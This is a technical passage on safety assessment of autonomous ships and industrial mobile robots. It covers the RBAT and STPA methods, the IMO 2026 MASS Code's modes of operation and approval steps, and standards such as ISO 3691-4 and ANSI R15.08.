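A separate computer compares the radar picture with AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their positions. If a vessel appears on AIS but not in the radar picture, the computer slows the ship almost to a stop. This counts as an independent measure only against vessels that transmit AIS, so small boats without it need a separate scenario.

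The same computer also wakes the crew. Suppose the other vessel is 12 nautical miles away and the two ships approach each other at 30 knots, as in the earlier example of response times. The crew then has 19 minutes but needs 20. If the ship had already slowed down, the crew would have about 43 minutes. But analysts must assume that the previous safeguard did not work, so the ship is still sailing at 15 knots and the alarm comes too late.

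Sailing at 13 knots at night would extend the deadline to almost 21 minutes, but the alarm still would not count because it relies on the same comparison as the automatic slowdown. One fault in the computer that makes this comparison could disable both.

Finally, the owner could have an operator ashore watch the ship's cameras all night. The operator might see another vessel's lights at 4 nautical miles, eight minutes before the ships meet. Reserving five minutes for the manoeuvre leaves the operator three minutes to respond, which should take about one minute. This safeguard qualifies because the operator does not depend on the radar or the alarm.

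| | Crew asleep, nobody ashore | Operator ashore on call | Operator ashore watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radar and self-checks | Moderate protection | Moderate protection | Moderate protection |
| Automatic slowdown | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Alarm to a person | Too late and not independent | In time but not independent | In time but not independent |
| Watching the cameras | Nobody | Nobody | Counts |
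| Effectiveness of safeguards | Medium | Medium | High |
| Risk | High | High | Medium |

Having an operator on call does not change the rating, although the same operator had 18 minutes to spare under the response-time rule. That margin depends on the alarm sounding. RBAT also covers the case where the radar wrongly shows an empty sea and no alarm sounds. A ship whose crew will be asleep needs to pass both tests.

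With an operator watching, the risk is medium, so the next step is to compare the reference ship with a conventional one. An officer on the bridge who lost the radar would still have a good chance of seeing the other vessel's lights. The two ships are equivalent only if the operator's cameras give roughly the same view as from the bridge.

This result depends heavily on the operator watching continuously. Kvinnesland and colleagues require owners to include continuous supervision in job descriptions and procedures, but a written duty is weak evidence that the operator will stay alert, as with the lock accidents on the Rhine and Moselle.

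### Trials on three ship concepts

DNV tested an earlier version of RBAT on the two uncrewed concepts and on a larger passenger and vehicle ferry with a bridge crew, a navigation system to assist them and remotely controlled machinery. Five DNV employees, including three of the method's developers, ran the tests in three half-day workshops and completed the remaining functions afterwards. They concluded that RBAT could identify the main safety problems of autonomous ships but needed changes to distinguish better between levels of risk. The trials could reveal faults in the method, but because no outsiders took part, they could not show whether different analysts would reach the same ratings.

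One fault of the early version was that almost every serious scenario ended in several deaths. It did not systematically consider speed limits and other restrictions, so a slow approach to a quay could look as dangerous as a full-speed collision. It also left out exposure. The scenarios tended to fall into two groups, one with no harm and one with catastrophic harm and too few safeguards. DNV added restrictions to the method after the trials, and the current version also includes exposure.

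The level of detail was a harder problem. If analysts examine "navigation" as a whole, they have to assume that any of the systems involved may have failed, which leaves few they can count as independent safeguards. The team found it hard to credit more than two. EMSA suggests using a broad analysis as a first screening and then dividing any function with an unacceptable risk into smaller parts. This is practical, but it means a ship's rating can improve only because someone analysed it in more detail.

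One trial closely resembled the reference ship's radar failure. A hardware fault left the cargo vessel unable to detect other vessels while an operator ashore was actively supervising it. The team credited three safeguards: the operator could intervene, and the vessel could hold its position or drop anchor. They rated the safeguards "very high" and the risk medium.

The current rules would probably give this vessel less credit. If a ship can still manoeuvre but a danger has gone undetected, holding position and anchoring help only once a person or system detects it. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore limit the number of safeguards in such cases to the number of independent ways to detect the danger, which is a clear improvement.

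Later projects confirmed that judging safeguards was the hardest part of the method, and DNV added a good deal of guidance on it. In 2023 the European Commission's draft *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed including RBAT in IMO's planned code for autonomous ships. According to Faivre's *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (2026), an IMO working group decided in June 2023 not to recommend any specific risk assessment method. Owners and administrations can therefore use RBAT or other methods.

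### Unsafe commands without a failure

The best-known alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. A controller might give a harmful command, omit a necessary one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why this could happen and how to prevent it.

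RBAT's guidewords are very similar to STPA's, and Kvinnesland and colleagues take their definition of a loss from the STPA handbook. The main difference is that STPA then produces requirements, such as "the automation must not change course while an operator is steering", but does not rate risks or count safeguards. An administration needs another method to compare a scenario with a fixed standard of acceptable risk.

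STPA is probably better at finding accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose the reference ship is nearing harbor and the operator ashore turns it to starboard to avoid a ferry. A crew member who has just woken up sees the ferry and turns the ship to port. Both commands are reasonable and nothing has broken, but the commands cancel out and the ship stays on its original course. An STPA diagram shows two controllers for one rudder, which makes the conflict easy to notice.

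RBAT can include accidents that happen without any component failing, called "systemic failures". When analysts examine one function, though, they normally assume the others are working as intended. This keeps the analysis manageable but makes problems between functions easier to overlook. An owner could use STPA to look for these problems and RBAT to rate any the analysts find.

### Whether risk follows the level of autonomy

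If autonomy levels ranked ships by risk, the two uncrewed concepts in DNV's trials should have had similar results, and the ferry with a bridge crew should have differed from both. The table shows the number of scenarios in which the team credited at least two independent safeguards.

| Concept | Bridge crew | Scenarios | At least two independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sea cargo vessel | No | 31 | 29 (94%) |
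| Small passenger ferry | No | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Large passenger and vehicle ferry | Yes | 19 | 4 (21%) |

The two uncrewed concepts have very different percentages, while the uncrewed ferry and the crewed ferry have the same one. This does not show that the cargo vessel is safer, because in the published examples the team analysed it in more detail than either ferry, which makes independent safeguards easier to find. The concepts also differ in their functions and surroundings. A fair comparison would take one ship on one route, change only the division of work between people and automation, and analyse every version in the same detail.

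Even this comparison probably would not show risk steadily rising or falling as autonomy increases. When a person stops watching and waits for an alarm, the ship often loses a safeguard, and many of its RBAT ratings drop by one step. When the owner installs a second detection system that works differently from the first, the ship gains a safeguard. A more autonomous design may include both changes, so its risk could move in either direction. Removing the crew also means fewer people can die on board, but it leaves nobody there to put out a fire.

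Risk may even be greatest in the middle of a scale, where control is transferred most often. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, studied ships at IMO's degree two, which are remotely controlled but have seafarers on board. They reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships and surveyed captains and researchers. The review identified 11 situations in which control must pass between the automation, the operators ashore and the crew. It was often unclear who should take over and how, which they consider a new risk to navigation. The study did not use accident data, so it can show where handovers may go wrong but not how often they do.

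Risk can also change while the level stays the same. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe one operator who supervises two vessels, both of which need continuous attention when they enter or leave port. If the vessels arrive at different times, the operator can count as a safeguard for each. If they arrive together, the operator cannot follow both, so neither has that safeguard until one of them has docked.

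## Modes of operation in the 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first international safety rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in resolution MSC.595(111). The code has no levels of autonomy. Instead, an owner describes who or what performs each function, who supervises it and where they are, for every phase of the voyage. This is close to what IACS requested in 2021, although the description is a table rather than a single number.

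### Scope and timetable

The code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. It excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft, so it would not apply to the small Oslo ferry in EMSA's trials. It also does not automatically apply to *Yara Birkeland*, which sails between Norwegian ports. IMO invites governments to use the code for smaller ships where practicable. This section assumes that the reference ship sails between two countries, which puts it within scope.

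The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO therefore wrote "should" throughout, and an owner must follow the provisions only if the flag administration makes them a condition of approval. SOLAS remains mandatory. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement by following the code instead, the administration records the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate.

A mandatory code will take longer than the voluntary one. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) describes the first timetable, in which IMO would adopt the voluntary code in late 2024 and the mandatory code would apply from January 2028. By December 2024, the committee had moved these dates to May 2026 and January 2032 (MarineLink, *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*). IMO still expects the mandatory code to apply from 2032, and expects the committee to adopt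 its text by 1 July 2030 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to reconsider. The earlier four-year delay suggests that the delegations' doubts are reasonable. Before the mandatory code, there will be an "experience-building phase" in which governments and industry report how the voluntary code works. The working group had no time to plan this phase in May, so the committee left the task for its December session.

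### What makes a ship a MASS

The definition of a MASS is almost unchanged from the scoping exercise, but the preamble now adds a lower limit, which the earlier definition lacked. A ship with more automation counts as a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing functions otherwise performed by onboard crew", as IMO puts it.

The code also applies only if the flag administration considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship. A container ship with a modern autopilot, fire alarms and an engine room that runs unattended at night can meet the existing rules, so it remains a conventional ship. The reference ship is a MASS because software replaces the officer of the watch at night and an operator ashore steers it into port.

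However, the limit is not sharp. "Augmenting" could describe a program that only advises an officer. IMO defines "autonomous" more narrowly, as processes or equipment "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. But a control action can mean gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting. A program that selects which radar echoes to track might therefore count as autonomous, even if an officer makes every decision about the ship's course.

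IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) proposed a stricter definition of autonomy as the ability to do all four things independently of human control. This would have excluded the radar program, but it would also have removed the condition that somebody has verified the system, which is the more useful part of the definition for safety. IMO kept both the verification condition and the broad meaning of "control action". Flag administrations will have to decide the doubtful cases and may reach different decisions.

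### What replaces the numbered degrees

A mode of operation is the condition under which a function runs: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. Under paragraph 8.6.2 of the code, IMO expects the owner's description of each mode to identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which agents, human or software, perform them;
- how they are supervised, and by which agents;
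- where the agents are, on board or elsewhere;
- which other systems and people are involved.

These answers cover four of the seven criteria that a scale can use: who acts, who monitors, where the people are and which functions the automation covers. The owner describes the surroundings separately, as limits on weather, traffic and area, and uses the procedures for changing modes to explain who takes over. Response time is the only criterion that the ship's documents don't cover separately, although it determines whether a takeover is safe.

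Modes can differ even within one function. IMO divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. For example, software could follow the route while an officer on board keeps the lookout. The ship would then have to meet the code's requirements for autonomous route-following but not those for autonomous situational awareness.

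The ship's safety certificate comes with a Record that includes a blank table for the modes. The version below is filled in for the reference ship, with the two voyage phases side by side. It leaves out fire detection and the unattended engine room because conventional ships have both.

| Function | Night passage: who performs it | Night passage: who supervises it | Port approach: who performs it | Port approach: who supervises it |
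|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Autonomous: software on board | Nobody awake; master and officers on call on board | Remote: operator ashore | Master, on board |
| Avoiding collisions and groundings | Autonomous: software on board | Nobody awake; master and officers on call on board | Remote: operator ashore | Master, on board |
| Following the route | Autonomous: software on board | Nobody awake; master and officers on call on board | Remote: operator ashore | Master, on board |
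| Firefighting | Crew on board, once awake | Master, on board | Crew on board | Master, on board |
| Mooring | Not needed | Not needed | Crew on board | Master, on board |

The table is clearer than IMO's degrees of autonomy were. It shows that only navigation is under remote control on the port approach, and three rows show that nobody is on watch at night.

IMO has no name for the mode in which the crew does a job in the ordinary way, so it appears in the table as "crew". The form also has no column for the other systems involved, such as the power supply and satellite positioning, but the owner lists the key systems elsewhere in the Record.

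### Master and remote operator

The code settles several questions that the scoping exercise left open. IMO wants every MASS to have a human master who can intervene when necessary. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. The master may work in a remote operations centre if no one is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is.

The reference ship's master therefore stays on board even while an operator ashore steers. If Norway applied the same rule to *Yara Birkeland*, the captain could not move ashore while the navigator stayed on board. The project plans to move the navigator ashore first, which would comply with the rule.

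IMO foresees that an uncrewed ship may pick up people in distress, and says the ship should be able to accommodate them safely and let them talk to the remote operations centre. Taken literally, the rule about the master means that the master should also be on board once they are, which is impossible in the middle of an ocean. Administrations will presumably make an exception for survivors.

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the STCW convention requires of seafarers. An administration may treat the remote operations centre as a place directly linked to the bridge, which would allow an officer to keep the watch from shore. According to IMO, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this, but the working group kept the provision.

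IMO does not limit the number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum crew, and a centre with several ships also needs a plan for dividing the watches. If an administration has approved operators for one ship, it may have to review that approval before they take on a second. This precaution is sensible because participants in the Trondheim experiments performed much worse with three vessels than with one.

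### From a failed radar to a contingency plan

A level of autonomy describes a working system, but owners also have to plan for failures. IMO distinguishes failures that affect one system from failures that affect the whole ship. The examples in the table are invented for the reference ship.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which one system works as intended | The lookout system needs two working radars |
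| Operational envelope | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including how people and systems divide the work | The ship may sail at night with one radar if it slows down |
| Degraded state | A system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | One radar fails and the ship slows down |
| Fallback state | The ship can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a state planned in advance | The second radar fails; the ship almost stops in open water and wakes the crew |
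| Contingency plan | The planned fallback state is no longer enough | The engine fails too and the ship drifts towards rocks; the crew drops anchor and calls a tug |

The distinction keeps ships from stopping unnecessarily. If every system that left its design domain forced the ship into a fallback state, one broken radar could leave the reference ship almost stationary in a shipping lane. The owner can avoid this by showing in advance that the ship can still operate safely at a lower speed with one radar.

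A fallback state must be safe enough to stay in until the ship can return to normal operation. The owner has to plan and test how the ship enters and leaves it, and the ship should be able to notify the crew and remote operators when it enters one. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need to have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If the ship is outside its envelope but has not reached a fallback state, for example because the system that should slow it down has failed, IMO calls this an "unsafe state".

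The code's terms are not entirely consistent. In the chapter on system design, IMO uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure, which elsewhere would be a degraded state. An owner who followed that wording could record the loss of a single radar as a fallback, so the mandatory version should correct it.

### The five approval steps

IMO sets out five steps for approving a ship. They may overlap, and the administration may accept a different process.

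1. **Preliminary design development.** The owner submits a concept of operations, the first design documents and a broad risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The owner adds a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks people and systems perform, a list of departures from existing rules and a test plan.
3. **Testing, simulation and other verification.** The owner tests the systems and then the ship. Simulations may support full-scale tests but should not replace them.
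4. **Final approval.** The owner shows that the results meet the agreed criteria and proposes what surveyors should inspect in future.
5. **Operation.** If equipment or assumptions change in a way that alters the concept of operations, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

Throughout, the code requires the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Owners may choose a suitable method for the risk assessment, and IMO lists RBAT and STPA among the references.

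During the third step, an administration can issue a provisional certificate that allows the ship to sail in a set area for a set period. IMO wants extra safeguards during these tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. The reference ship could begin with an officer awake on the bridge every night, as *Yara Birkeland* sailed with a navigator on board. The owner would then need more evidence than uneventful nights with an officer on watch to show that the ship is still safe while the officer sleeps.

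### How the four degrees fell out of use

IMO wrote the four degrees for the scoping exercise "and for no other purpose", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee Gives New Guidance for Vessel Autonomy*. When the exercise ended in 2021, however, one option was still a code suitable for all four degrees. In April 2022 the committee asked the group drafting the code to consider amending the degrees if time allowed, according to Cain and Orford.

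In April 2023, a working group of three IMO committees agreed that a human master should be responsible for every MASS, "regardless of mode of operation or degree or level of autonomy" (IMO, *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, 2023).

IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* records that in June 2023 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed on "modes of operation" and "operational envelope" as working terms. IMO's later summary of that meeting made the master responsible "irrespective of mode of operation". The draft that IACS reviewed in February 2024 and the adopted text also mention only the mode.

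IACS's meeting-by-meeting history of the drafting includes no formal decision to abolish the degrees. They probably fell out of use because the drafters had found a term that could describe each function separately.

No numbered degree of autonomy remains in the adopted text. The word "degree" appears only in the definition of a MASS ("to a varying degree") and in two unrelated phrases in the annexes, "degree of detail" and "high degree of transparency". According to IMO, one delegation still used the older vocabulary in the committee in May 2026, when it spoke of "higher levels of autonomy".

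The four-degree scale also still appears in the press. Morgan (2026) writes in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, that the code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and describes each one. This is incorrect and could mislead owners about which ships the code covers. Degree one seems to describe most of the world's fleet, but IMO excludes ships that merely have more automation. A ship that nobody could override would fit degree four but would not comply with the code, which requires a master who can intervene.

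### Acting alone while people stand ready

An autonomous process determines control actions "without human intervention" (paragraph 4.2), but the crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions (paragraph 8.7.2). It is not obvious how both provisions can apply to the same function.

Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the duty of human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The IMO acknowledges the problem in paragraph 8.7.2 but does not elaborate, so Friedman questions whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice.

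The adopted text was not yet public, so Friedman worked from a draft in which the definition of "autonomous" had a different number and somewhat different wording. The main criticism still applies because the adopted text contains both provisions. Friedman's supporting argument from the requirement for minimum manning on board is weaker, because the adopted text lets remote operators fill the required posts and the master work ashore, so the minimum on board can be zero.

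The two paragraphs are compatible if one describes what the system does and the other describes what people can do. If software steers a ship all night and nobody touches the controls, the software has acted without human intervention, even though an officer could have stopped it at any time. Another paragraph supports this interpretation, because in it IMO wants people to have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before they take control. People who had to watch continuously would already know the situation and would not need that time.

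The ship should also raise an alert when a critical system "is about to exceed" its operational design domain. Together, the early alert and the time to respond closely resemble constrained autonomy, although IMO does not use the term or the formula.

This reply leaves some difficulties unresolved. IMO also wants people to be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which no handover at sea can guarantee. And "ample time" could mean two minutes or forty. Friedman is right that the code needs more explanation. The mandatory version could provide it by requiring owners to state the maximum response time and response deadline for each mode.

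Friedman also asks whether remote operation can be autonomous, with systems on board and ashore communicating without people. The IMO defines a remote operator as a person, but an agent can be software, and the owner has to state where each agent is. An owner could therefore enter "software, ashore" in the table. Both "autonomous" and "remotely operated" would fit this entry, so the mode label would be less informative than the entry. A warehouse robot that follows routes from a central server is hard to classify for a similar reason.

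The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans cause, so Friedman sees a risk that pollution caused directly by technology might not count under the convention. Keeping people involved, even at the expense of autonomy, could help solve this problem.

### Whether the crew may sleep

If "always prepared" means awake, the reference ship's night passage does not comply, because everyone responsible for the ship is asleep. If it means able to take over in time after an alert, compliance depends on the ship's speed. In the earlier example, the crew was a minute too slow at 15 knots. Slowing to 13 knots would satisfy SINTEF's rule but leave a margin of less than a minute, which is hardly "ample".

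The watchkeeping rules are a greater obstacle. IMO calls for "an appropriate and effective watch", and the ship must also comply with the collision regulations, which require a proper lookout. The code's rules on who may share a watch mention only the crew on board and remote operators. This weakens any argument by the owner that a second computer is keeping the watch, even though software can supervise a function. Because nobody is awake on the ship or ashore, the night passage probably does not comply, however early the alarm sounds.

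A qualified operator who keeps watch from shore would solve most of this. Paragraph 8.7.2 does not specify whether each responsible person must be prepared at all times or only the team as a whole. The second reading is more reasonable, because a conventional ship is considered prepared while its master sleeps and an officer keeps watch. The same arrangement reduced the risk of a radar failure in the RBAT example.

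The master's sleep might still be interrupted, because IMO wants the navigation system to alert the master whenever circumstances require a departure from the voyage plan. The plan sets limits on how far the ship may deviate. If those limits are narrow, a detour around a group of fishing boats could wake the master. Wider limits would allow more sleep, but the owner would have to show that the software can be trusted with larger detours. Paying for a night watch ashore would also offset part of what the owner saves by leaving the bridge empty.

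### The cost of giving up levels

Without levels of autonomy, a flag administration has to examine each ship's modes, risk assessment and test results individually. This is harder for administrations with few specialists, and IMO reports the concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. The work may also have to be repeated if a ship changes its flag, because its certificate lapses and the new administration must be fully satisfied before it issues another.

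The four degrees would have saved little of this work because they came with no technical requirements. A level shortens approval only if everyone knows what a ship at that level must have. IACS considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. In 2017 it found that 191 of its resolutions required people on board. It is now preparing recommendations on risk assessment and on communications, which could give administrations common requirements for particular functions.

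The lack of a short label mainly affects ports, insurers and others who must sort many ships quickly. Crossley advises owners who must declare a "degree of autonomy" to make sure the answer reflects the ship's actual mode of operation, which is hard to do with a single number.

The new certificate is a partial substitute. It has nine boxes, one for each chapter of specific requirements, and the administration ticks those where existing rules were impracticable or insufficient. The reference ship's certificate would probably have ticks next to navigation, connectivity and remote operations. These would show a port official which parts of the ship are unusual, but the official would have to read the table to learn whether software or a person is steering and whether anyone is awake.

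The experience-building phase could produce better labels. IMO reports that Japan has proposed a standard feedback form for it. If owners of similar ships describe their modes in similar ways, administrations could turn common combinations into standard modes with fixed requirements. One might be "software on board navigates, a qualified operator ashore keeps watch, and the crew is on call". Administrations could then approve similar ships faster, and ports would know whom to contact at any hour.

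## Safety rules for industrial mobile robots

Safety rules for industrial mobile robots have no numbered degrees of autonomy like the four that IMO dropped when it wrote the 2026 ship code. The rules mostly concern where people can walk, how fast the machine moves and how often its safety equipment is allowed to fail.

Four sets of rules cover most of these machines. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), usually called ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. North America has the R15.08 series, which begins with the American National Standards Institute's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020). ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), or ISO 17757, covers machines such as haul trucks and excavators. The fourth is a law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the Machinery Regulation.

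| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the duties depend on |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023 edition; a revision is in draft | Who can enter the area, speed, clearance, and the reliability each safety function needs |
| ANSI R15.08 | Part 1 from 2020, reaffirmed in 2026; Part 2 from 2023; Part 3 from 2026 | What the robot carries, and whether a company makes, integrates or uses it |
| ISO 17757 | 2019 edition, confirmed in 2024 | The site, its infrastructure, and whether the machine needs an operator for part of its work |
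| European Union, Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; amended in July 2026 | Whether the machine needs an operator all the time, whether people can reach it, and whether its safety functions learn |

The last two do ask about autonomy, but with only two possible answers each.

### Zones for driverless trucks

ISO lists "automated guided vehicle" and "autonomous mobile robot" side by side as examples of a driverless truck. A cart that follows a wire and a robot that plans its own route therefore come under the same rules. Both have an automatic mode, in which no operator needs to intervene. The standard does not cover trucks on rails or trucks that a person steers remotely.

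The draft revision is more explicit and would cover trucks "independent of their level of autonomy", according to SFS's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026), the Finnish notice that invited comments on the draft. A note defines "level of autonomy" here as the type of navigation. This meaning is much narrower than in the robot taxonomies, where the term usually refers to how work is divided between people and machine.

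The truck's surroundings matter more. ISO defines several kinds of zone, and the protection a truck needs depends on which one it is in:

| Zone | Who may be there | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | People who work around the trucks | The truck detects people in its path |
| Operating hazard zone | The same people, in a part of the operating zone with an extra hazard, such as low clearance | Lower speed and warnings as well |
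| Restricted zone | Authorised people only | An enclosure keeps everyone else out |
| Confined zone | Nobody | An enclosure keeps everyone out, so the truck may not need to detect people |
| Public zone | Anyone | Not covered |

A truck usually needs at least half a metre of clearance on each side so that a person can step aside rather than be trapped against a rack. Where a wall leaves less, or where the truck has to switch off part of its detection to pick up a pallet, it normally has to slow to about 0.3 metres per second.

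A truck can detect people by touch, with a pressure-sensitive bumper, or at a distance, with what ISO calls a "virtual bumper". This is usually a laser scanner that monitors an area in front of the truck, called the protective field. Engineers test detection with two cylinders that represent parts of a person. An upright cylinder 70 millimetres across represents a lower leg, and a cylinder 200 millimetres across, laid on the floor, represents a body.

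### Performance levels

The levels in these rules rate reliability, not autonomy. ISO refers to a separate standard for control systems, ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, which means failing without stopping the machine.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
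| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | Less than 0.1 |

Engineers find the required level by asking how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. A loaded pallet carrier can cause serious injury and is among people all day, but someone who sees it coming can usually get out of the way. That combination leads to level d, which ISO 3691-4 also requires for detecting people.

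At level d, dangerous failures are rare for any one robot but add up across a fleet. Forty robots that each run 4,000 hours a year total 160,000 hours. At the upper limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, one robot in the fleet would lose its detection about every six years. This would hurt someone only if a person were in the robot's path before anybody noticed the fault.

A performance level does not measure autonomy. A wire-guided cart and a robot that plans its own route both need to detect people at performance level d, while a very autonomous robot in a confined zone may not need to detect them at all. The performance level also does not measure how much of the surroundings a scanner covers. A typical safety scanner scans a flat plane near the floor, so it can work perfectly and still miss a forklift's raised forks at chest height.

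### Whether the reference robot stops in time

The protective field has to be longer than the distance the robot needs to stop. That distance has two parts. The robot first continues at full speed while the scanner and control system react, and then it brakes. With a safety allowance added, the field must be at least

S = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + Z,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and Z the allowance for measurement errors and brake wear.

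Suppose that the reference robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared with a full load. Suppose also that the allowance is 0.2 metres and the field reaches 1.6 metres ahead. On a 5 per cent downward slope, gravity reduces the deceleration to about 1.0 metre per second squared.

| Situation | Reaction | Braking | Total with allowance | Against a 1.6 m field |
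|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level floor, 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.40 m | 0.20 m to spare |
| Level floor, 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 2.13 m | 0.53 m too short |
| Down the ramp, 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.78 m | 0.18 m too short |
| Down the ramp, 1.4 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.98 m | 1.60 m | Just long enough |

A robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so increasing the speed by a third increases the braking distance by more than three quarters.

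The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. If somebody looking at a phone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the two collide about half a second after the scanner detects the person, while the robot is still moving at nearly 1.2 metres per second. A longer field would help, but it would also make the robot stop for people who were never in danger, so a site has to rely partly on marked walkways and training. This is one reason ISO 3691-4 does not cover public zones.

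### When the robot plans its own route

The figures above apply whether a person or the robot chooses the route. Suppose the reference robot first follows a fixed 300-metre loop that an engineer has walked and measured, and the warehouse later lets it plan its own route to each pallet. The robot's stopping distance, the scanner's required field and performance level, the emergency stop and the test cylinders all stay the same.

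The area that somebody has to assess grows from the old loop to the whole warehouse. The loop avoided the ramp to the loading dock, but the shortest route to some pallets now goes down it, and a field of 1.6 metres is too short there at the robot's normal speed. At a blind corner where a person can step out from behind a rack 0.8 metres ahead, the robot can go no faster than about 0.95 metres per second. The warehouse might have fifty such corners, compared with perhaps three on the loop.

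If the warehouse marks the ramp as forbidden on the robot's map, only the planning software keeps the robot off the ramp, and ordinary planning software has no performance level. An error in the map could send the robot down at full speed. The warehouse could instead put a barrier across the ramp, limit the robot to 1.4 metres per second everywhere with a speed control of the required reliability, or buy a scanner with a longer field.

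The robot moves up several levels on the scale by Beer and colleagues when it starts to plan its own route. It would move up just as many levels in a warehouse with no ramp or blind corners, where the danger would hardly change. The new level might prompt someone to repeat the assessment, but they could not work out from it where to look for hazards.

### Maker, integrator and user

The R15.08 series mainly sets out who is responsible for noticing hazards such as a ramp. ANSI divides the series by stages in the robot's life, with one part for each company involved.

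The first part is for the manufacturer, who must design a robot whose risk is acceptable in a "specified operating environment" and provide the information others need to use it safely. ANSI reaffirmed this part in 2026 without technical changes.

The second, ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2023), is for the integrator, the company that installs the robots. It covers integrating, configuring and customising a robot or fleet for a site, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications* (2023).

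The third, ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), came out in April 2026 and is for the company that uses the robots. It covers safe use, risk assessment and the management of changes to the robots and to the "current operating environment".

If the manufacturer specified level floors and the user later builds a ramp, the current environment no longer matches the specified one, and the user has to deal with the difference, even though the robot's level of autonomy stays the same. The idea of a specified environment resembles the operational design domain of an automated ship system, but the R15.08 series also makes clear which company has to keep checking that the environment still matches.

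The series also sorts robots into three types:

- **Type A** is a mobile robot without attachments.
- **Type B** has an attachment such as a lift or conveyor.
- **Type C** has a robot arm.

The reference robot is Type A if a forklift driver loads it and Type B if it lifts pallets itself. The types describe hazards rather than autonomy. A Type C robot has an arm that can swing out beyond the area the scanner protects, so it needs extra safeguards even if a person controls every movement of the arm.

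In the United States, the way a vehicle navigates affects which safety standard applies. ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 covers guided vehicles, while R15.08 covers robots that can plan a path. A manufacturer who replaces wire guidance with a laser map may have to follow a different standard, even though the danger to pedestrians is much the same. ISO covers both types in a single standard, which seems more sensible.

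### Mining machines and a collision in Western Australia

ISO 17757 comes closest to a scale of autonomy because it distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous machines. A semi-autonomous machine works on its own for part of its cycle and needs an operator for the rest, such as a self-driving wheel loader with a remotely operated bucket. BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* explains that the standard excludes automated features that perform a single function and machines with only remote control, which a separate standard covers.

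Most of the safety work concerns the system around the machine. ISO covers the supporting infrastructure, hardware and software as well as the machines. A mine typically sets aside an area for autonomous operation and controls who may enter it. Some vehicles with drivers still have to go in, for example to spray water on the roads to keep the dust down.

In August 2014, an autonomous haul truck and a water cart with a driver collided at a surface mine in Western Australia. The state's Department of Mines and Petroleum investigated and published its findings as Significant Incident Report No. 226. The truck had turned across the water cart's path while following the route assigned by the control system. It detected the water cart but was going too fast to stop in the remaining distance.

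The department found that the water cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. It also criticised how the mine managed changes when planning roads and assigning them in the control system.

Knowing the truck's level of autonomy would not have revealed this hazard. By analogy with the SAE levels, the truck was at Level 4 on every road in the mine, including those where no other vehicle could cross its path. Everyone knew that it had no driver, but the water cart's driver needed to know that the truck was about to turn.

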